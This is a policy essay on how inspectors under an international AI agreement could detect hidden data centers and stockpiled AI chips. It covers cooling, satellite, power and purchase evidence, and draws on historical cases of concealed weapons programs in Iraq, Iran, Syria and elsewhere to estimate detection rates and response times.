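Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names cooling as a key reason why outsiders can find large data centers. The equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, and its size shows roughly how much heat the site produces. Epoch AI counts the units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

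power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost identical to the figure in a permit document.

Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the calculated figure, although Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. For Colossus, the method gave 200 to 500 MW, enough for about 133,000 to 333,000 H100s at 1.5 kW per chip. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

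Cooling can also help inspectors find a site they didn't know about. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so 3% is still well over 100,000. Clusters smaller than 10,000 H100e use ordinary cooling equipment. Some large sites have no visible cooling. Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

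Water use is a further clue at sites that cool by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 150 MW of heat entirely this way would take about 62 kg a second, or 5,400 tonnes a day, which would fill about two Olympic swimming pools. Power stations and paper mills can use as much. Low water use doesn't rule out a suspected site either, because air-cooled chillers use very little.

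### Satellite images

The clearest test of satellite detection comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that it identified every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because the true detection rate below 10 MW could still be around 50%.

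Clymer's test shows that a program can recognize a large data center in an image, which is easier than searching a country for one. A search must also produce very few false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of America's commercial buildings, inspectors would have nearly 6,000 false alarms to check.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about such searches. In its study, a trained image analyst concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even the largest may look too much like other industrial buildings, and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories. Clouds can also block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost thousands of dollars.

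Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center from a tip. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its researchers searched images of one county, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also come across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing power in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. This is impressive for a group using mostly public sources, but few of the owners were trying to hide their data centers. Epoch AI also mostly prioritizes the largest sites, so its coverage is probably a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could find. It warns that unknown data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

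Satellites work much better when inspectors already know the location. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. Satellite images taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel apparently wasn't close to complete until August.

Construction is also the best time to look, because images of the foundations can show where the rows of racks will go. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the whole Abilene site takes a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. Observers would see much less if a project converted an existing factory, as xAI did.

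Infrared images can help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW data center at Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 showed all its rooftop cooling in place, but SynMax concluded from thermal images that the site was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so independent tests would be more convincing.

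Infrared detection depends heavily on resolution. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded research team, has used thermal data from the Landsat 8 satellite to study heat from data centers. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one. Newer commercial satellites have 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu (2025) published an image at that resolution showing the cooling systems and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, which shows that a legitimate facility can look similar to one with hidden AI chips.

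A 10 MW cluster in a 2,000-square-meter building gives off 5 kW per square meter, about five times as much as strong sunlight. But infrared sensors measure surface temperatures, and much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor. Infrared is therefore better for showing that equipment is running than for counting chips.

### Network traffic and ground sensors

Network traffic is a weak sign of a cluster at a single site because almost all the data the chips exchange stays inside the building. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the outside traffic is mainly occasional transfers of training data, software and saved models, which many other businesses could generate, and a site doesn't need an internet connection. Projects spread over many sites have to communicate, but Rahman found that they may need less bandwidth than an ordinary home connection provides.

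Sensors near a building can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from compressors and fans. Seismic sensors are especially useful for underground sites, which satellites can't photograph. All of these sensors have to be close to the target, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a whole country.

### Signs of chips in storage

None of these methods would find 12,500 servers in a warehouse. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of how the chips got there and of preparations to use them.

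The search for imported chips can start with customs records. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's imports of AI hardware with what its declared data centers need. Value per kilogram can help identify the relevant shipments. Eight H100s cost $272,000 at release, so a 130 kg server containing them would be worth about $2,100 per kilogram, far more than most freight. This works only if the declared contents and value are true, and the smugglers who labeled servers as tea presumably lied about both. Customs records also don't cover chips made domestically.

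Follow-up checks can catch some false declarations. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. An agreement on chips could use similar checks to find out whether a buyer still has the servers and has a use for them.

Banks and insurers may know about transactions that customs officers don't. At release prices, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.4 billion. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and one report in the early 2010s helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. An insurer asked to cover $3.4 billion of goods in a warehouse would also want to know what they were. These records are more likely to expose a company than a government, which can pay through its own agencies and doesn't need to buy insurance.

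The owner of hidden chips may have to buy more cooling and power equipment before using them. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers for about 200 MW of cooling, so running a reserve of 100,000 H100s would require roughly 90 chillers of the same kind. It would also require large transformers, which have recently often taken two years or more to arrive. Hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers buy the same equipment, so a single order is weak evidence of hidden chips. Inspectors could compare what suppliers delivered with what they found at declared sites, as in a chip balance. They could use a gap of 90 chillers to decide which buyers to question, though it would not prove that anyone had hidden chips.

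Network equipment is a more specific sign of AI chips than power or cooling. Large H100 clusters usually have about one high-speed network card per chip, along with thousands of switches and many optical cables. Other heavy users of power or cooling, such as aluminum smelters and supermarkets, don't need this equipment. However, the cards often come installed in the servers, and an owner may have bought the rest along with the chips, so there may be no later purchase to detect.

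These purchases could give early warning if the owner had no site ready. An owner that had equipped a site before signing the agreement would need to buy almost nothing and could have the chips running within about three months.

### Whether to track chips or search for sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory rather than on finding secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that distributed training lets many small sites do the work of a large one. Chips come from only a few suppliers and are closer to the AI activities that an agreement would regulate. Chip tracking also covers chips in storage, which searches for data centers cannot find.

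Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as one of four verification tasks. They propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar quantities, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement because they are less robust. Inspectors could not install monitoring devices at an undeclared site, so intelligence agencies and people with inside knowledge would presumably matter most there.

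The two reports disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor data centers as well as chips, and neither report expects satellites to be enough. Chip tracking is the better method for chips made after an agreement begins, but it does little to find chips that disappeared earlier. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that existing records would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Inspectors have to search for sites to find those chips. If they tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, at the start of the agreement.

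*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody was hiding them. If someone was, it can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though it concludes that the upper end would be difficult to hide. The lower figure is based largely on Clymer's test, so the real size limit for a hidden site could be quite different, especially if an intelligence agency with better sensors is searching.

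### Combining several weak methods

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. If the methods fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Here each p is one method's chance of finding the site. Suppose that over a year, satellites have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, electricity monitoring 40%, purchase records 30% and insiders 50%. These numbers are only illustrative. The combined chance is:

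1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 90%

Methods of detecting hidden chips probably won't be independent. At large sites, a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of power, which is why *How to Catch a GPU* describes satellite images and electricity monitoring as independent. But both methods get worse as sites get smaller. Small sites also need less equipment and fewer staff, so purchase records and insiders become less useful too.

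To see how much this matters, suppose that 30% of possible hidden sites are invisible to some of the methods, and that those methods do better on the remaining sites, so their average success rates stay the same:

| How the methods fail | Chance of missing the site |
|---|---|
| All four independently | 10% |
| Satellites, electricity and purchase records share the 30% blind spot | 17% |
| All four share it | 31% |

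In the last case, adding a fifth or tenth method with the same blind spot could never bring the chance of a miss below 30%. These averages are also too optimistic, because a government that knows which kinds of site inspectors tend to miss will build one of those. The inspectors' chance of finding that kind of site might be 50% if insiders could still reveal it and close to zero if they couldn't.

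Splitting the chips among many sites doesn't necessarily help the cheater, though. If a reserve of 100,000 H100e were spread across 100 sites and inspectors had only a 3% chance of finding each one, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this again assumes that the chances are independent. Sites with the same design would probably share strengths and weaknesses, so inspectors might find several or none.

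False alarms limit how sensitive the methods can be. If two methods each wrongly flag 1% of 6 million buildings, inspectors who investigate every alarm will have to check nearly 120,000 buildings. If they investigate only buildings that both methods flag, the number drops to 600, assuming the false alarms are independent. The real number would be higher, because a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine could easily trigger both alarms. Inspectors would also miss most of the hidden sites in the example above, where only 20% are flagged by both satellites and electricity monitoring.

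The most useful additional method is therefore one that fails for different reasons, such as a whistleblower program. Baker and colleagues write that how well these programs work depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. A small staff makes a leak less likely, but a single technician could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above or a warehouse that uses no power.

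## How hidden weapons and facilities were found in the past

There have not yet been treaty inspections for AI chips, but several governments have hidden nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some hid production sites, which need staff, materials and power for years, as a secret chip factory or a running cluster would. Others hid stocks of weapons or material, which are more like a reserve of boxed chips.

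### Iraq's enrichment program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. In 1982 it secretly began developing a way to enrich uranium with magnets. In this method, a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms passes through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of U-235 more sharply than that of the heavier U-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked it in Iraq. Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War, call this a major error in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

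An estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers took part in Iraq's nuclear program. The main plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, had room for 70 uranium enrichment machines. At full performance, the machines would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight were running when the Gulf War began, but Iraq was already building a duplicate plant in the north.

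Iraq developed its early machines at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, which IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. The inspectors saw only the declared areas, which covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The IAEA had the authority to request special inspections elsewhere but had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record of any NPT member asking it to do so in Iraq.

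Tarmiya had a 175 MW substation, enough to supply a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. An underground line several kilometers long fed the site, which shows that a government can bury the power supply of a plant that needs as much electricity as a large cluster. During the war, analysts noticed Tarmiya but took it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. They learned how important it was partly by luck, when an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

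After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programs and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. On April 18, 1991, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and found stripped buildings, burned records and rubble that someone had moved to cover traces. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed that the electrical supply was much too large for a transformer factory, which is what Iraq said the site was. During their visit, an engineer who had worked on the magnet project fled Iraq and described it. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large metal discs that turned out to be the magnets.

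A second team searched for the magnets. On June 23 it asked to enter a military compound where Iraq was keeping the equipment, and the guards refused. When Iraq let the inspectors in three days later, the compound was empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection until then, so on June 28 the team arrived at another base without warning. The guards refused again, but inspectors who climbed a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove around the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. On July 7 Iraq admitted to three kinds of enrichment work and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

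Iraq's secret nuclear program stayed hidden through nine years of ordinary inspections, but inspectors uncovered it within 45 days once they could go anywhere. The new powers were only part of the reason, because the inspectors also had help from Iraq's defeat in war, a defector and foreign intelligence. Before 1991, the IAEA's policy was not to work with intelligence agencies.

Even these inspections missed an attempted breakout with declared material. Shortly after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. Inspectors had nearly unlimited rights but failed to learn of the program for four years. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Within days Iraq invited the IAEA to collect information that Kamel had supposedly ordered officials to withhold, and this information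 revealed the crash program.

### Gaps in the accounts

UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons largely by checking imports. In 1988 Iraq bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. By 1995 the inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. That July, Iraq admitted growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria at Al Hakam, a plant that inspectors had visited and Iraq had passed off as an animal feed factory. After Kamel defected, it also admitted filling 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents.

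The Iraqi case is probably the closest precedent for a chip balance. Inspectors took a total from foreign suppliers' records and subtracted what Iraq could explain. The missing amount was far too large to be a bookkeeping error. The inspectors still needed four years to get an admission, even though they were already visiting the right building.

Iraq also shows that gaps in a country's weapons accounts can mislead. It secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons in 1991 but could not fully document their destruction, so its accounts still had gaps after the weapons were gone. The United States cited these gaps as a reason to invade in 2003, but the search afterward found no stockpiles. A country that scrapped 50,000 chips without keeping records could come under the same suspicion.

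The IAEA used chemical analysis to find a discrepancy in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea stated in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its plant, and laboratories analyzed the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Chemists remove the americium when they separate the plutonium, so the amount that has built up since the separation shows when it took place. The samples pointed to several campaigns in different years, but they couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had made. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

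The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea that seemed to hold waste from plutonium production. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. Outsiders have never established how much plutonium it held back. Inspectors looking for chips would have no dust to test, because a training run leaves no chemical traces.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

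The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the following year began greatly expanding its secret biological weapons program, using a civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. The convention provided no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account of the program after defecting to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological sites to foreign visitors.

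An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, possibly with help from an intelligence agency. The plant had been under construction for about two years. IAEA inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, and Iran eventually admitted that its centrifuge program went back to 1985. The American, British and French governments watched Iran build the plant at Fordow for some time before they announced it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, presumably because it had learned that they knew.

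Rival governments can learn of a site well before the public does, as they did with Fordow. The date when governments find out matters more for an agreement on chips, but it usually stays classified. Published histories therefore make some secrets seem to have lasted longer than they did.

Past cases also show how rarely insiders come forward. If Iraq's nuclear program employed on average half of its eventual 27,000 people over nine years, they did about 120,000 person-years of work before one of its engineers fled in 1991. A covert chip project with 1,000 staff would do 2,000 person-years of work in two years. At Iraq's rate of one defector per 120,000 person-years, the project would have less than a 2% chance of producing one in that time. This estimate is very crude, since other Iraqis may have secretly informed foreign governments, and anyone in the program who talked risked their life.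 But it weakens MIRI's argument that some of a secret network's technicians would reveal it, at least for a state that punishes informers severely.

### Chemical stocks in Libya and Syria

Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, verified the declaration. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found and declared several hundred shells filled with mustard gas that his government had kept back for nearly eight years, while other countries treated Libya as a model of disarmament.

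Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a sarin attack in Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them. Syria also named 26 locations. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW says it has reason to believe there were about 100 more.

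The inspectors suspected early on that Syria's declaration left something out. From 2014 they were unable to confirm that it was complete, but they found no hidden weapons while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. After his government fell in December 2024, the new one cooperated, and by November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites and interviewed experts from the old program. They concluded that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the program out of the declaration, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also mentions evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site.

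By then the OPCW had picked out five sites in the northwest where it expected to find more. The new government did not fully control the area and needed months to make the visits safe. In March 2026 the OPCW had to evacuate its team because of the war with Iran, and inspectors did not reach the high-priority sites until May. In the coastal and central regions they recovered more than 70 rockets and bombs, ingredients for sarin, and mixing equipment, as Abdulghany recounts in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* The rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the findings still needed careful examination.

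In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Its inspectors identified more suspected equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, an article from Syria's state news agency. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Flatoff (2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a fully accurate declaration is possible, partly because of Israeli air strikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what it called his remaining chemical weapons, which probably destroyed evidence too.

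The weapons found so far are a small part of what Syria once had. Even if each of 70 munitions held 200 kg of chemicals, which is probably generous, the total would be 14 tonnes, or about 1% of the declared stock. This estimate leaves out the sarin ingredients and anything still hidden. A country can give up 99% of its stock under international supervision and still keep enough to kill many people. If two governments could locate 98.5% of AI chips, as the AI Futures Project claims, the hidden share would be slightly larger, at 1.5%.

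### How long sites and stocks lasted

The table shows how long each government had been hiding something before outsiders had public evidence of it. Several starting dates are approximate.

| Case | What the government hid | Time hidden | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment (site) | Plant for 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, and a copy under construction | 9 years (1982–1991) | War, defector, intelligence, inspection | Iraq declared the program; inspectors had the equipment destroyed |
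| Iraq, enrichment (stock) | About 100 truckloads of equipment; nearly 400 tonnes of uranium | 10 weeks after Iraq's first declaration; longer for the uranium | Intelligence and an unannounced inspection | Iraq handed over what it had buried |
| Iraq, biological (site) | Al Hakam, which made anthrax and botulinum toxin | 7 years (1988–1995) | Import audit | Inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996 |
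| Iraq, biological (stock) | 25 warheads and more than 150 bombs | 4 years (1991–1995) | Defector | Iraq said it had already destroyed them |
| Soviet Union, biological (sites) | Network with tens of thousands of staff | 16 years (1973–1989) | Defector | Yeltsin's admission; military sites stayed closed |
| Iran, Natanz (site) | Plant planned for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2 years (2000–2002) | Exile group, possibly intelligence | Inspections, later UN sanctions |
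| Iran, Fordow (site) | Plant for about 3,000 centrifuges | 3 years (2006–2009) | Intelligence | More sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| North Korea, plutonium (stock) | Unknown amount, perhaps one or two bombs' worth | About 3 years until the discrepancy; never located | Sampling | North Korea refused inspection |
| Libya, chemical (stock) | Several hundred mustard gas shells | Nearly 8 years (2004–2011) | Change of government | Libya destroyed them by 2014 |
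| Syria, chemical (stock) | More than 70 rockets and bombs, and sarin ingredients | Over 12 years (2013–2026) | Change of government | Destruction of 42 bombs so far; search continues |

The five sets of production sites stayed secret for between 2 and 16 years, with a median of 7. The stocks stayed secret for between ten weeks and more than 12 years, and outsiders never located North Korea's plutonium. The cases are too few, and the ranges too similar, to tell whether production sites or stocks are harder to find.

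Defectors, foreign intelligence and audits exposed hidden production sites while the governments that built them were still in power. But inspectors found hidden stocks only after the governments that hid them had fallen, except in Iraq, which had lost a war. In Syria and North Korea, inspectors realized fairly quickly that the accounts were wrong but didn't know where the missing material was. Inspectors using a chip balance might similarly find a gap within a year and then spend a decade looking for the chips. Libya is more worrying because its declaration seems to have raised no public alarm.

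### Turning the cases into a yearly rate

Analysts have no agreed yearly detection rate for hidden weapons programs, and the inspectors' accounts of Iraq don't attempt one. A rough rate is easy to calculate, if every program has the same chance of discovery each year:

yearly rate = number of discoveries ÷ total years in hiding

For the production sites in the table:

5 ÷ (9 + 7 + 16 + 2 + 3) = 5 ÷ 37 ≈ 13.5% a year

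At that rate, a covert project would have about a 25% chance of being discovered if it lasted 740 days and about a 5% chance if it lasted four and a half months.

These figures are probably too high because the list includes only programs that somebody found. Suppose that three other governments each ran a secret site for 20 years without anyone finding out. They would add 60 years of hiding and no discoveries:

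5 ÷ (37 + 60) ≈ 5% a year

The chance of discovering the 740-day project would then fall from 25% to about 10%. Nobody knows whether zero, three or ten cases are missing. Syria could easily have been a missing case, because its hidden bombs would still be only a suspicion if Assad were in power.

Five cases are also too few to estimate a precise rate. Even if the list were complete, a 90% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 28% a year, and that assumes the cases are independent. Two are Iraqi programs that the same lost war helped to expose, and two others are Iranian plants, so the five cases provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

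The average also combines cases in which inspectors had very different powers. Soviet biologists faced no inspectors, while Iraq faced weak ones until 1991 and then some of the strongest in history. The rate for an AI agreement would depend on how much power its inspectors had. A similar calculation for stocks would be even less useful. Without Iraq, the only stocks anyone located were Libya's and Syria's, so the result would mostly reflect how often dictators lose power.

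The record supports the modest conclusions that a determined state can hide a large program for years from inspectors who may visit only declared sites, and that a gap in the accounts can be real even if inspectors find nothing behind it for a long time. It can't support a claim that an agreement would catch, say, 90% of covert chip projects.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Insiders exposed several of these programs, so an agreement should make it easier for insiders to talk. The engineer from Iraq and Pasechnik both had to leave their countries before they could. A useful program would therefore offer asylum to informants and their families, enough money to start again, and a way to contact inspectors that their own government doesn't control. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports narrow and confidential, which might make governments more willing to accept the program.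 They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready, because these need no new technology.

MIRI's draft relies on whistleblowers for both its chip and research rules. It also supports independent intelligence work by the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues explain. Inspectors in Iraq similarly used foreign intelligence to learn where to look. But the accused government can dismiss such evidence as invented, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble checking it.

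The draft would also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site whether or not its owner has declared it. In Iraq, a three-day delay was enough to clear a military compound. A reserve of 100,000 H100s would fit in about 150 shipping containers, not much more than Iraq's convoy of 100 trucks, so its owner could probably move it just as fast. A running cluster would be harder to hide, because the chillers and power equipment would remain after the chips were gone. Inspectors would need to arrive without notice and have the right to stop vehicles from leaving, a right they had in Iraq but the Iraqis ignored.

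The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but a government may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Iraq's three-day delay would have been legal under that rule. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, presumably because a request amounts to an accusation and an empty building would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by giving each side a fixed number of challenge inspections a year and expecting it to use them all, so that inspecting a warehouse and finding nothing would be routine.

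Governments would find these inspections hard to accept because they would have to include military bases, which are an obvious place to hide chips. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors into its bases with almost no notice. Negotiators could limit the inspectors to looking for servers, power and cooling, and let the host cover unrelated equipment, but each exception would also give a cheater somewhere to hide chips.

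The agreement would also have to define what a refusal of access means. Baker and colleagues point out that it could treat refusal as a violation in itself and as presumptive evidence of a more serious one. The other side would then not have to prove what the site contained. This rule would not have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had, because North Korea was willing to leave the treaty rather than open two waste sites.

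## What must happen between detection and completion

Finding a hidden cluster doesn't stop it. Somebody has to confirm what it is, governments have to decide what to do, and their response needs time to work. Breakout time is useful only in comparison with how long all this takes:

warning time = breakout time − time to detection

response time = confirmation + political decision + time to take effect

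The other parties can stop a violation only if the warning time is longer than the response time. A breakout time of one month might be enough if governments detected the violation within three weeks and could act within another week, but even a year gives no protection if they need two years to act.

### How long each stage has taken

Past cases give a rough idea of each stage:

| Stage | Case | Time taken |
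|---|---|---|
| Detection | Iran's undeclared plant at Fordow | About 3 years |
| Confirmation | From Iraq's denial in April 1991 to its admission of enrichment work | 80 days |
| Political decision | From Iran's first open breach of the 2015 deal to the European request for UN sanctions | Over 6 years |
| Effect | From that request to the return of the sanctions | 31 days |

The European governments used snapback, a procedure the UN Security Council created in Resolution 2231 when it endorsed the 2015 deal. Normally any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, any country in the deal could report "significant non-performance" by another, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* explains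 that a permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. A Council member was supposed to propose the resolution within the first 10 days, according to Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025).

On August 28, 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran (Davenport, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2025). On September 19, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to extend the deal, and the sanctions returned on September 28 (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). The European Union's own trade restrictions took effect two days later, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

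Snapback worked quickly once invoked, but the Europeans took years to decide to use it. Iran had usually told the IAEA about its breaches beforehand, so they needed almost no time to detect or confirm them. They presumably hesitated in part because the United States had left the deal first. They acted only when snapback was about to expire, and even then they offered Iran an extension if it resumed talks, cooperated with inspectors and addressed concerns about its enriched uranium. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

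The sanctions also led Iran to say it would suspend an arrangement, less than three weeks old, for restarting cooperation with the IAEA. Penalizing one violation can therefore make the next one harder to detect.

### Iklé's question

Before most arms control treaties existed, the American strategist Fred Iklé examined the idea that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He did so in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 study for RAND, and developed the argument in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection - What?". Negotiators were then concentrating on how to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. Iklé argued that a government might cheat even if it expected to be caught, because it might think it could discourage, evade or endure the response.

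The chance of punishment is roughly:

chance of punishment = chance of detection × chance of a response

If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a hidden cluster but other governments have only a 20% chance of responding seriously, the cheater faces an 18% chance of punishment. If the chance of detection is only 50% but the chance of a serious response is 60%, the chance of punishment rises to 30%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a believable commitment to act may do more for an agreement than better sensors.

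Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive measures. A restorative measure returns the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. It deters poorly, because the cheater gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up no worse off. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure leaves the cheater worse off than before, for instance through a military buildup. But the injured country must then accept higher spending and a more dangerous rivalry, so the cheater may doubt that it will follow through.

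Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought people forgot violations too quickly. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful, since later treaties created inspectorates and procedures for handling violations, but he warns that allies may not believe the evidence. After the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, for example, it failed to persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. He adds that countries a violation does not threaten may see little reason to help punish it, as when Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations. Whether many countries would punish a chip violation probably depends on how many think advanced AI endangers everyone.

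### Ways to respond to hidden chips

Economic sanctions are the easiest response to agree on but are unlikely to stop a training run that has already begun. The project already has its chips and needs only electricity, staff and some spare parts. Sanctions work by changing a government's mind, and Iklé expected them to affect cautious cheaters more than adventurous ones. Sanctions do sometimes help. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said they were instrumental in influencing its leaders.

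Cutting off supplies of chips, memory and chipmaking tools has a similar weakness. It could seriously hurt a party that still had to expand its production, but a party with 100,000 working H100e could finish its run before it needed new deliveries.

The other side could instead match the increase by using its own chips for a forbidden run. A country with a large declared stock could do this within weeks. Matching is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and might make sense if the main worry is that a rival will gain an advantage, but it increases the danger if the worry is that anyone will build uncontrollable AI.

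Sabotage and military force act on the cluster itself. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet malware to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Sabotage can be quick, but only if the attacker has already found a way in, and a secret cluster may have no connection to the internet. Missiles don't need a network connection, but the attacker has to know the cluster's location and accept the risk of war. Success may also be temporary. American intelligence estimated that the June 2025 strikes on Iran lengthened the time it needed to build a weapon by only about six months.

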